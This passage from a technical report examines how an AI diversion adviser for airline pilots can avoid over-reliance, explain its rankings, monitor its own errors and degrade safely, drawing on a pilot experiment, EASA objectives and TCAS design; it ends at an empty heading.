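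The third case tested whether pilots relied too much on the system. A power cut had closed Hamburg, the destination, and the system recommended Hanover, which is close and has good ground transport. But the system had no traffic data, so it did not account for the other Hamburg flights that were also diverting to Hanover, which was running out of space. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

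| Help given (8 pilots per group) | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 3 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 | 5 |

Before the session, the researchers told every pilot that the AI considered only the information in the table. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover anyway, so a warning during training is probably not enough to protect a crew from a gap in the system's data.

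The hints also introduced a bias. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Many pilots considered these runways perfectly usable but found the red hard to ignore, and one said the colour was why he had looked at Hanover. A colour threshold can therefore act as a recommendation even if the designer meant only to show a fact, so it needs the same care as the ranking criteria.

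### How much can 32 pilots show?

Zhang and colleagues compared each AI group with the table-only group using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The probability was 0.02 for recommendations, 0.14 for hints and 0.28 for the combination, so only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an increase in errors. A two-sided test of the first comparison gives 0.04, and a standard correction for making three comparisons would raise the one-sided 0.02 to about 0.06.

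The size of the effect is very uncertain. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, which includes both no effect and a very large one. The result also depends on which outcome is counted. Two of the table-only pilots who avoided Hanover did so because Berlin was closer, and did not mention traffic. If only pilots who avoided Hanover because of traffic are counted, there were 5 in the table-only group and 2 in the recommendation group, and the same one-sided test gives p = 0.16.

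The evidence that hints are safer than recommendations is weaker still. Comparing those two groups (4 against 6 pilots choosing Hanover) gives a one-sided probability of 0.30, and comparing the combination with recommendations alone gives 0.16. The experiment supports the idea that a recommendation can draw pilots away from something the system leaves out, which fits the icing results, but it doesn't establish which form of AI help is best.

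The experiment had other limits. The pilots flew alone, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic or agreed with the first. The pilots came from four German airlines, and only two of them were captains. The recommendations came from the hand-tuned scoring formula, so the experiment tested how pilots respond to advice, not how well a trained model chooses airports.

### Does a busy crew need a recommendation?

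Showing only facts leaves the crew to compare the airports themselves, perhaps with an alarm sounding and little fuel to spare. The decision times give this objection some support. After the engine failure, pilots with only the table took 85 seconds longer than those given recommendations, 99 seconds longer than those given hints and 119 seconds longer than those given both. The 85-second difference was not significant at the usual threshold. An aircraft flying at 360 knots covers about 12 nautical miles in 119 seconds.

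The delay did not appear in every case. In the heart-attack case, most pilots checked only the nearest airport, which took little time with the table alone. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry, and the times were similar in all four groups. Pilots decided no faster with recommendations alone than with hints in any of the three cases, perhaps because they had to check a recommendation they had not expected. In the heart-attack case, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although that difference also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Some of the pilots with both had already picked out Casablanca in normal flight and needed only to confirm it.

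Timing started when the pilot called up the system or switched it to emergency mode, so it left out any earlier planning. This makes the hints look better than a measure of total effort would. But continuous hints are meant to move effort from an emergency to a quiet cruise, and a crew would probably welcome that. The preparation was less useful after the engine failure, because the aircraft had flown on while the pilots dealt with the engine, and in the Hamburg case, because they had prepared for something more urgent.

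A busy crew also has less time to notice bad advice. *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019) reports experiments in which novices rerouted air traffic with a tool that offered one or three routes. Higher workload made them rely more on the tool. An unreliable tool did little harm when workload was low, but performance was worst when the tool was unreliable and workload was high. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) found a similar pattern in a laboratory shape-sorting task: people relied more on the aid when the task was difficult, and an unreliable aid could hinder them. A crew is therefore most exposed to bad recommendations when it is busy, which is also when good ones would help it most.

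Zingale and Woroch advise showing one recommendation when a tool is highly reliable and several when it is not. They would let a tool make recommendations if it is right at least 70% of the time. That threshold might be tolerable for ranking usable airports, where a poor choice causes delay or inconvenience, but it would be far too low for deciding whether a runway is long enough. People who had learned when the tool was less reliable did better under high workload, so crews should probably learn the specific situations in which the adviser is less reliable, such as at mountain airports.

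An assistant can save pilots much of the work without recommending anything. Of the 32 pilots asked about the tablet assistant, 30 said its greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they now collect from several places. Facts can also be quick to read. One pilot interviewed by Zhang, Liu and Hußmann said he doesn't work out whether a hydraulic pressure of 270 bar is correct, because he can see that the needle is in the green range.

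For the diversion adviser, a reasonable compromise would be to show facts and marked limits during the cruise and, when the crew ask for a ranking, to show the best two or three usable airports side by side with the figures for each. Several pilots in the diversion study proposed hiding the recommendations until the crew had made their own choice, much as a good captain asks for the first officer's opinion before giving one. Other research has found that such delays reduce over-reliance, but people dislike them and get no help while they wait. A delay therefore seems unsuitable when there is a fire on board, though it might be acceptable when the destination has closed and the aircraft has plenty of fuel.

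### Which reasons should come with the advice?

EASA's guidance requires no special explanations for a Level 1A system, which it expects to work much like existing equipment. It does require them from Level 1B upwards, and one of its examples at that level is an assistant that proposes a diversion. Under objective EXP-10, the developer has to work out how much explanation each output needs. Objectives EXP-11 to EXP-17 then cover five attributes:

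| Attribute | What EASA asks for | In the diversion adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability (EXP-11) | A clear and unambiguous explanation | "Runway 200 m too short with brake fault" |
| Relevance (EXP-12) | The user can judge from it whether the advice is appropriate | The runway, fuel and weather figures that decided the order |
| Level of abstraction (EXP-13, EXP-14) | Detail that suits the task, situation and user, and that the user can adjust if the system allows customisation | One line for each airport in an emergency, more in the cruise |
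| Timeliness (EXP-15, EXP-16) | A defined moment for the explanation, and more on request | The main reason with the ranking, the rest one tap away |
| Validity (EXP-17) | A valid explanation for each relevant output | The stated reason really did affect the ranking |

EASA lists several things an explanation might contain, including the system's goal, the context it considered, the weight of each factor and the sources of its data. No crew could read all of that in an emergency, so the developer has to choose which to include. The pilots in the diversion study mostly wanted to know what the figures covered. Only three wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport, and only four wondered how it weighted the criteria.

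Explaining advice doesn't always make people more careful with it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that people managing simulated uninhabited vehicles used advice more accurately when they could see more of what it was based on, although showing the system's confidence did not help. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that explanations have often increased blind trust, even among experts. The difference may be whether the explanation gives people something they can check.

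In the brake-fault example, the fault message never reached the adviser, so it put Airport A first. If it gave the reason "Runway 400 m longer than required", the explanation would be clear, relevant and reassuring, but wrong. If it also displayed "Aircraft faults received: none", a crew who had just dealt with a brake fault would have a good chance of spotting the error. The most useful reasons to show are probably the inputs that the crew already know from another source. It would also help to list what the ranking ignores, such as traffic and hospitals, next to the ranking, though the Hanover result is a reason to test whether crews act on such a list.

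The Cranfield pilots had a related complaint that their assistant read out checklist items they could already see. One pilot would rather have heard what it was doing. For an adviser, the equivalent is to explain a change. "B now second: runway closed at 14:20" is more useful than repeating the whole ranking.

*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) is for developers of FAA tools that raise alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans. These tools serve air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance, so a cockpit developer could borrow design principles from the guidance but could not use it to show that an aircraft complies with the rules. Zingale and Woroch, writing for the same field, recommend showing which factors contributed to the advice and the conditions in which it is less reliable.

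EXP-13 is one of two EASA objectives that need more work. Its guidance suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail than those who distrust it. That is a reasonable description of people's preferences, but a trusting crew is the most likely to miss an error. The adviser should therefore keep its key inputs on the screen even if the crew have chosen the shortest explanations.

EXP-17 requires valid explanations but doesn't include a method for demonstrating validity. This is difficult with a trained model because a plausible reason can be easy to generate yet unrelated to the score. One practical test is to change the input cited in the explanation and run the model again. If the adviser's stated reason for ranking airport B above airport C is that the aircraft would land at B with more fuel, then giving C the same fuel as B should narrow the gap between their scores. If the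 scores don't change, the explanation is false, even if B is the better airport.

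## How can the system detect that its advice may be wrong?

During a flight, the adviser can only check for signs that its ranking may be wrong, because it has no correct ranking to compare it with. These signs include a sensor that has stopped sending data, a situation unlike the training examples, or a result that breaks a known limit. A monitor is a function that makes these checks while the system runs.

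EASA sets four objectives for detecting advice that may be wrong. EXP-04 requires an indication of confidence in the model's output, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty. EXP-05 requires a monitor on the inputs, EXP-06 requires one on the outputs, and EXP-07 requires one on the confidence from EXP-04. None of them gives a detection rate or a limit on false alarms, so the developer has to choose both and defend them. A related objective, EXP-08, requires the system to record the monitors' results.

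The table follows the data through the adviser. The four objectives do not mention an independent calculation, but it can support EXP-06.

| Check | Objective | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor validity and age | Ordinary avionics practice | Dead sensors, broken links, old weather reports | A fresh value that is wrong |
| Input range | EXP-05 | Values outside the limits shown for the model | Odd combinations of ordinary values |
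| Input distribution | EXP-05 | Situations unlike the training data | Familiar situations that the model gets wrong |
| Model confidence | EXP-04, EXP-07 | Close calls, and cases where several models disagree | Confident errors |
| Plausibility of the output | EXP-06 | Results that break a known rule | Wrong results that obey every rule |
| Independent calculation | Supports EXP-06 | Software or data errors on one side only | Errors in data that both sides use |

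### Checking the inputs

Each message that reaches the adviser should carry a time and a status flag, so that the software can reject data that are too old or that the sender has marked invalid. A missing message is harder to interpret. In the brake-fault example, the adviser received no fault message and treated the aircraft as healthy. If the aircraft's fault computer also sent "no faults" every second, the adviser could tell a healthy aircraft from a broken link. A sensor can also freeze at a believable value, so it helps to check that readings which ought to vary do vary.

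The next check, required by EXP-05, is a range check. It compares each input with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), the range of inputs for which the developer has shown the model's performance. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a check for a model that finds runways in camera images. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set limits of angle and attitude. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in a published training set were inside the limits. Developers can therefore also use the check on their training data, before the first flight.

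A range check treats each input separately, so it can miss an odd combination. Suppose that landing distance increases with aircraft weight in the training data, with a correlation of 0.9. In a new case, the weight is two standard deviations above average and the landing distance is two below. Each value would pass a range check, but the combination suggests that one of them is wrong.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for cases like this. One common method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case lies from the training average and allows for the way the inputs vary together:

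D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of inputs, μ is the list of their training averages, and Σ is a table of how much each pair of inputs varies together. The odd case has a D² of 80. A case with weight and landing distance both two standard deviations above average has a D² of 4.2. If the two inputs are normally distributed, about 1% of training cases have a D² above 9.2, so a threshold of 9.2 would flag the odd case and accept the other.

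However, a model can be right about an unfamiliar case and wrong about a familiar one. Dario and colleagues therefore treat monitors of the model's internal values or outputs as a separate category, and judge them by whether they catch actual errors.

### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More training examples reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A larger safety margin may be enough to handle aleatoric uncertainty such as a gusty wind, but when the training data has a gap, the margin itself may be unreliable.

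Many methods express only aleatoric uncertainty. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, point out that models built from decision trees predict a constant beyond the last split in their training data. These models' uncertainty estimates also stop growing there, although they should grow.

An ensemble measures both kinds. The developer trains several models, usually with the same structure but different random starting points, and compares their answers:

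total variance = average of the models' own noise variances + variance of their predictions

Suppose five models score Airport B at 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, and each estimates the noise in its score at 3 points (illustrative figures). The noise variance is 9 and the variance between models is 2, so the total variance is 11 and the standard deviation is about 3.3 points. For a mountain airport, the same models give 40, 60, 75, 85 and 90, with the same noise estimate. The variance between models is 330, so the total is 339 and the standard deviation is about 18 points. A single model would have given the same uncertainty for both airports, because its noise estimate did not change.

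The models may also all give the same wrong answer, because they were trained on the same examples. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, ensembles ranked predictions by risk well but underestimated the size of the errors. A developer could use the spread of the models' predictions to pick out doubtful cases without relying on it to estimate how large the error is.

### Calibration

A confidence figure is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its recommendations are right about 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other level. To check this, the developer runs the model on cases not used in training, groups its recommendations by stated confidence, and calculates the percentage that were right in each group.

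Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations with 90% confidence, of which 820 are right, and another 3,000 with 99% confidence, of which 2,940 are right. It is overconfident by 8 percentage points in the first group and by 1 in the second. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives an expected calibration error of 2.75 percentage points. This average is much smaller than the first group's gap, so the gap for each group is worth reporting too.

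The developer can often correct a miscalibrated model without retraining it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to locate the four corners of a runway in an image and estimate its uncertainty about each. The estimated uncertainties were slightly smaller than the actual errors, and the paper suggests enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

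Good calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If the adviser is right 99% of the time and attaches "99%" to every recommendation, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong. The stated confidence also has to vary from case to case, a property that statisticians call sharpness.

### A margin from 999 past cases

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin with a statistical guarantee, and it works with any kind of model. Suppose that experienced pilots score the airports in 999 past diversions that the developer kept out of training. For each diversion, the developer records the largest gap between the model's score for any airport and the pilots' score. With an error allowance of 5%, the procedure is:

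1. Sort the 999 gaps from smallest to largest.
2. Calculate k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where N is the number of cases, ε is the error allowance and the brackets mean "round up". Here k = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.
3. Take the 950th smallest gap as the threshold. Say it is 8 points.
4. In flight, treat each score as uncertain by plus or minus 8 points.

For a new diversion, the pilots' scores for all the airports are guaranteed at least a 95% chance of falling inside these margins. If the new diversion is of the same kind as the other 999, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, and in 950 of those places it is no larger than the threshold. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases would not change their probabilities. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses the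 same formula to limit how often a warning system misses a dangerous manoeuvre.

If Airport B scores 80 and Airport C scores 74, each with a margin of 8 points either way, B's range is 72 to 88 and C's is 66 to 82. These ranges overlap, so the adviser has weak grounds for ranking B first. If C scored 60, its range would end at 68, below the bottom of B's range, and the order would stand.

The method needs an enormous number of cases to reach the tiny probabilities in a safety assessment. k falls within the list only if N is at least 1/ε − 1. An allowance of 5% needs 19 cases, but an allowance of 1 in 100,000 needs 99,999, and few airlines have records of that many diversions.

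### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee no longer holds when flight conditions differ from the calibration data, for example if the airline opens routes to colder airports or starts using the adviser on a different aircraft type. The calculation still gives a margin of 8 points, and nothing indicates that this is now too small.

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including concrete strength, power-plant output and the wear of simulated turbofan engines. All the methods were meant to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. When the test data resembled the training data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. When conditions changed sharply, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an answer. Only one of the datasets relates to aircraft, so the exact figures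 won't carry over to an adviser, but the fall was large across very different methods.

The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, and abstains when too few do. After a sharp change, it abstained on 85% of cases. That may be the safe response, but it would leave a crew without advice most of the time. The few intervals it did give were not always reliable either. On the concrete data, only 67% of them contained the true value.

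If the developer can put a limit on the change, a stricter threshold restores the guarantee. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) sets this threshold by adding the limit to the required coverage. If the required coverage is 95% and no event's probability has shifted by more than 2 percentage points, the developer aims for 97% and takes the 970th smallest gap. It is difficult to know that the limit is 2 points and not 10. A shift of 5 points or more would raise the target to at least 100%, and no usable threshold could then restore the guarantee.

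The guarantee also holds only on average over all diversions. If 5% of them involve mountain airports, coverage could be 60% there and 96.8% elsewhere, and still average 95%. Mountain airports could be calibrated separately, but the 999 cases would include only about 50 such diversions. The threshold would then be the 49th smallest of 50 gaps, which one or two unusual flights could change greatly. Some grouping, for instance by terrain or type of fault, is still worthwhile, but no method can guarantee coverage for every possible situation from a limited number of cases.

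### Checking the output

EXP-06 requires the system to monitor whether its outputs stay within their performance limits. The adviser can't measure its own accuracy in flight, but it can check each ranking against conditions that any correct ranking must meet. Every airport it lists as usable must have a long enough runway. Extra fuel must never make an airport unusable. If a 1-knot change in wind moves an airport from first place to last, something is probably wrong.

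The runway model from Valentin and colleagues has a geometric version of this check, adapted from one that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The software finds the aircraft position that best fits the four predicted corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position and compares them with the predictions. If the model has misplaced one end of the runway, no position fits all four corners and the differences are large. In the test cases, the team moved the far end by 184 metres, and the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. They published no detection rate and tried only this kind of error. The check can also miss errors when all the corners are wrong in a matching way, because a false position can then fit them perfectly.

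A monitor can be simpler when the limit it checks is easy to define, such as a runway's length. Feldman and colleagues simulated a monitor that warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before sideways acceleration passes 0.5 g. Their method compares the aircraft's predicted state with earlier safe and unsafe examples, and it kept missed warnings below the chosen maximum. A simpler version used the predicted acceleration as the warning score, with a threshold calibrated in the same way, and it was the only alternative that their method did not outperform. Comparison with examples is meant for limits that are hard to define precisely.

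The last check repeats an important calculation using separate software and data. If the adviser gives a landing distance of 1,700 metres and the airline's performance software gives 2,300, the adviser should flag the difference. The developer has to set a tolerance, because two sound methods rarely give exactly the same result. If both programs use the same data and those data omit a brake fault, both may give 1,700 metres and the check won't detect the error.

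### How well do monitors work in experiments?

Much of the recent experimental work on monitors for aviation models uses runway images. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in series around a small runway detector and tested them on 2,212 synthetic images. The first was the check on position and attitude. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third compared the detector's internal values with those recorded during correct detections. By a strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20% of the images. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

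| Monitor | Images rejected | Model's errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Image appearance | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 11% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors caught half of the errors by rejecting 41% of the images, but rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the model was wrong 18% of the time. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than chance. Dario and colleagues note that the monitors' combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and treat this as evidence that they complement each other, but the gains from random rejections would add up in much the same way.

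The comparison slightly disadvantages the first two monitors, which are meant to reject images from outside the approved conditions even when the model gets them right. The monitors were also deliberately simple, and the researchers consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

The appearance monitor did better on images that the researchers had corrupted. With the strongest random noise, the model failed on 82% of images and the monitor rejected every one. The monitor of internal values caught only 6% of the errors in the same images, probably because the noise had disturbed those values. With light fog, however, the appearance monitor rejected 40% of the images but caught only 37% of the errors. It detected unusual images well, but this did not reliably identify the model's errors.

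In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke the model's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns, many of which correspond to things like runway edges and threshold markings. Their monitor checks whether enough of the relevant patterns are present, and needs only about 34 of them. In a test, a randomly chosen image with a runway scored higher than a randomly chosen image without one 96% of the time. That result doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which would depend on the threshold. A missing runway is also easier to detect than an estimate that places the runway's corners 20 pixels out. The method is attractive because an engineer can see which patterns were missing.

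*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the box that a detector draws around a runway. The target was for boxes to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time, and the enlarged boxes did so 74% to 77% of the time. Before the enlargement, the detectors scored about 97% on the usual accuracy measure, yet hardly any of their boxes contained the whole runway. The method met its target, but allowing 30% of boxes to miss part of the runway is far too high a failure rate for landing an aircraft. All four runway studies use versions of the same image collection, LARD, so they are not four independent tests.

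A monitor can check a trajectory prediction against the aircraft's actual track soon after the prediction is made, which it mostly cannot do with diversion advice. *FlowATC* (2026) describes a model that predicts many possible tracks for an aircraft over the next two minutes. The spread of the tracks could serve as a measure of confidence, but the model does not itself monitor whether its predictions are wrong.

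The closer work on monitoring concerns road traffic. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes failures that often go unnoticed because the predicted path still looks reasonable and the stated uncertainty does not rise, even though accuracy collapses. It detects these failures by monitoring prediction errors over time. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) presents an earlier method based on CUSUM, a classic procedure that adds up the amounts by which errors exceed a normal allowance. Both methods reduced detection delay on real driving data.

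The diversion adviser could apply CUSUM to its fuel predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal allowance is 20 kilograms for every ten minutes of flight and the alarm level is 80 kilograms. Errors of 50, 40 and 60 kilograms in three successive ten-minute periods exceed the allowance by 30, 20 and 40. The running total rises from 30 to 50 to 90, so the third error triggers the alarm. None of these errors would have exceeded a fixed limit of 80 kilograms. However, this method works only for predictions that can be compared with what happens on the flight. If the crew divert to B, nobody finds out how a landing at C would have gone.

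### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 piece of advice in 1,000 is wrong, and that a monitor detects 95% of wrong advice and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct advice. In 100,000 pieces of advice, 100 are wrong and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 that are correct. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general:

share of alarms that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

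where p is the share of advice that is wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The monitor is still doing something useful. Advice that it doesn't flag is wrong only about once in 20,000 times, compared with once in 1,000 without it.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the model is wrong. In the earlier example, the model was wrong 10.5% of the time at mountain airports. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 92% of the alarms there would be correct. A test set with unusually many errors, such as one full of corrupted images, will therefore make a monitor's alarms look far more reliable than they will be in service.

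Adding checks makes false alarms more frequent. If six checks each raise a false alarm on 1% of correct advice, and do so independently, about 5.9% of correct advice will trigger at least one false alarm.

### Choosing the threshold

Most monitors produce a number, such as a distance or a confidence score, and the developer sets the threshold for rejecting advice. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also rejects more good advice. The table shows three illustrative settings for one monitor, again with 100 errors in 100,000 pieces of advice.

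| Setting | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed: 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| Middle: 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict: 99% detection, 10% false alarms | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |

If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the middle setting does the least harm overall. If it does 10,000 times as much, the strict setting is better, even though 99% of its alarms are false. It therefore makes sense to use different settings for different failures, such as a strict one for listing an unusable airport and a looser one for putting two good airports in the wrong order.

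In a certification project, the safety assessment comes first and limits the developer's choice of threshold. The earlier calculation was based on the monitor missing no more than 10% of wrong advice, which rules out the relaxed setting. Of the two remaining settings, the middle one has far fewer false alarms. If that is still too many for a crew to tolerate, the developer can't lower the threshold and needs a better monitor or a better model. The developer also has to keep a separate set of cases for the final test, because the cases used to choose the threshold can't also prove that it works.

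### Confident errors that no monitor flags

Some errors pass every check. Suppose the brake-fault message disappears inside the fault computer, which keeps sending "no faults" on time. The adviser's data pass the freshness and validity checks. A landing distance of 1,700 metres is within range and normal for the aircraft's weight, so the distribution check passes too. All five models in the ensemble agree on Airport A, whose runway is 400 metres longer than the adviser's estimate of the required length. The performance software also agrees if it uses the same fault list. Only a separate source, such as a pressure sensor in the brakes or a pilot who enters the fault by hand, would reveal the problem.

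Tests by Lawal and colleagues on simulated engines show another way this can happen. The models learned from engines with compressor wear, then had to predict the remaining life of engines that could also have fan wear. The sensor readings of the two groups overlapped widely, so the inputs looked familiar, but the same readings meant something different. The method that abstains on unfamiliar inputs cannot detect this kind of change.

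A monitor also can't flag missing information that the system was never designed to receive, such as data on the traffic heading for Hanover in the diversion experiment.

For the safety assessment, the developer therefore needs to measure how often wrong advice gets past all the monitors together, using cases where experts have established the right answer. Multiplying the monitors' separate miss rates could give too low a figure because monitors, like models, can miss the same errors, as all of them would with the lost brake fault.

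## What should it do once part of it has failed?

When a monitor rejects a ranking, the software has to show something else. If the developer hasn't specified what, the crew might see an old ranking, part of a ranking, or a blank page that could mean several things. The developer therefore defines degraded modes, in which the adviser offers less than its full function, and rules for moving between them.

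### A mode table for the diversion adviser

All the settings in this table are illustrative.

| Mode | Entry condition | What stays available | What disappears | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full advice | Required data are valid and every monitor passes | Facts, runway and fuel checks, ranking on request | Nothing | Any entry condition below |
| Reduced advice | Weather for a candidate airport is over 70 minutes old | Runway and fuel checks, airports in order of distance, old weather reports with their age | Ranking, scores and reasons | Fresh weather arrives; go to "recovering" |
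| Advice withheld | Data are complete, but a monitor rejects the result | As for reduced advice | Ranking, scores and reasons | Three results in a row pass; go to "recovering". After a third rejection in 10 minutes, only a pilot can restore the ranking |
| Failed | A self-test fails, or fault messages stop for 10 seconds | The name of the manual procedure | Everything the adviser calculates | A pilot restarts it; go to "recovering" |
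| Recovering | Data return, or a pilot restarts the adviser | Whatever the previous mode allowed | The new ranking stays hidden | All checks pass for 60 seconds, or one fails and the previous mode returns |
| Off | A pilot switches the ranking off | As for reduced advice | Ranking, scores and reasons | A pilot switches it on; go to "recovering" |

Reduced advice and withheld advice look much alike on the screen, but the crew should treat them differently. It may be worth waiting a few minutes for the next report if the weather data is stale, but waiting probably won't help if the model is outside the conditions it was trained for.

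The adviser goes directly to "failed" if it loses the fault messages, because every landing distance depends on them. In the brake-fault example, an adviser that kept running its runway checks without those messages would still mark Airport A as usable.

### Why old advice has to go

An old weather report is still accurate for the time printed on it, so it can stay on the screen with its age shown. A ranking is about what to do now, so it can become wrong even if no figure on the page changes.

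Suppose the adviser last ranked the airports at 14:00, when the aircraft could land at Airport C with 2.4 tonnes of fuel left. The aircraft then flies directly away from C for 20 minutes, burning 2.4 tonnes an hour. That uses 0.8 tonnes, and flying back to its 14:00 position would use about 0.8 more. The aircraft would now land at C with about 0.8 tonnes left, but the frozen page would still show 2.4.

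A computer that has stopped can't erase its own output, so the display has to remove it. If the adviser normally sends a result every 30 seconds, the display software could delete the ranking after 90 seconds without a new one. This timer has to run outside the adviser's computer, or the same fault could stop both the adviser and the timer.

### Time limits, hysteresis and latching

A second kind of time limit sets how long a fault must last before the mode changes. Datalinks often drop out for a second or two, and a ranking that vanished each time would be useless. But the crew may be reading bad advice during the wait. The 10-second limit on fault messages does little harm while the crew are still comparing airports, whereas news of a closed runway should take effect at once. In general, the system should withdraw advice quickly and restore it slowly.

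Hysteresis means using one threshold to leave a mode and a different one to return to it. Suppose the adviser withholds its ranking below 90% confidence, and the confidence alternates between 89% and 91% at each 30-second update. With a single threshold, the ranking would appear or disappear 20 times in ten minutes. If the ranking returns only above 95%, it disappears once and stays hidden.

Latching keeps a system in a degraded mode after the fault has cleared, until a person acts. It suits intermittent faults, such as a loose connector that may work for a minute and then fail again. However, a harmless glitch can remove the function for the rest of a flight if the crew are too busy to restore it. For the adviser, a reasonable compromise is to latch failures that recur or have no known cause, and to let the system recover automatically from a late weather report.

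### How TCAS steps down

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the kind of system involved at Überlingen, has used modes like these for decades. It issues a traffic advisory to help the crew look for a nearby aircraft, and a resolution advisory to direct them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), a circular for airlines and other operators, describes the transitions between modes.

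In the normal mode, TCAS gives both traffic advisories and resolution advisories. In the traffic-only mode, it still tracks other aircraft but gives no resolution advisories. TCAS automatically goes to standby or "fail" if the transponder or radio altimeter fails, or if it loses barometric altitude. It has separate failure messages for itself and for its traffic display. A TCAS failure does not latch, unlike the adviser's "failed" mode, so full function returns once the fault clears.

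Near the ground, TCAS withdraws its advice in steps:

| Height above ground | What stops below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 feet | Instructions to descend faster |
| 1,100 feet | Instructions to descend |
| 1,000 feet | All resolution advisories |
| 500 feet | Spoken traffic advisories |

Each limit has 100 feet of hysteresis in either direction. A descending aircraft loses its resolution advisories at about 900 feet and a climbing one regains them at about 1,100, which stops them switching on and off repeatedly over hilly ground. If an advisory is active when the aircraft descends past the limit, TCAS drops it without announcing "Clear of Conflict", because the other aircraft may still be there. Similarly, when the adviser's warning about Airport B disappears because its data are no longer available, the page must not look as though B has become safe.

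TCAS also gives way to more urgent warnings. When a stall, windshear or terrain "Pull Up" warning sounds, TCAS switches to traffic-only mode, mutes its voice alerts, and stays in that mode until 10 seconds after the warning ends. The adviser could similarly hold back any new ranking until the crew have finished dealing with the warning.

Pilots can select the traffic-only mode, for instance when a failure limits the aircraft's performance. The FAA wants them to return to the full mode as soon as possible. In traffic-only mode, other aircraft's systems treat theirs as if it had no TCAS, so the two aircraft can't coordinate a climb with a descent. Relying on pilots to remember to switch back is therefore a hazard.

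### Terrain warning

A terrain awareness and warning system has two main parts. The older part uses the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, and warns of hazards such as a high rate of descent close to the ground. The newer part compares the aircraft's position with a stored map to warn of terrain ahead. If the position becomes unavailable or too inaccurate, the newer part shuts down and the older warnings continue. Pilots can also inhibit the newer part without losing the older warnings, for example when landing at an airport missing from the map.

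This works because the older part doesn't need the map or the satellite position. The same design would suit the adviser's runway and fuel checks, which can keep working if the trained model fails, provided they run separately from it and have their own route to the data.

A wrong position that seems valid causes more trouble than a missing one. False satellite signals can trigger a false "Pull Up" warning, which then puts TCAS into its traffic-only mode, so a fault in one system removes advice from another that was working properly. Developers therefore have to check mode changes across the whole cockpit.

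### Air France 447

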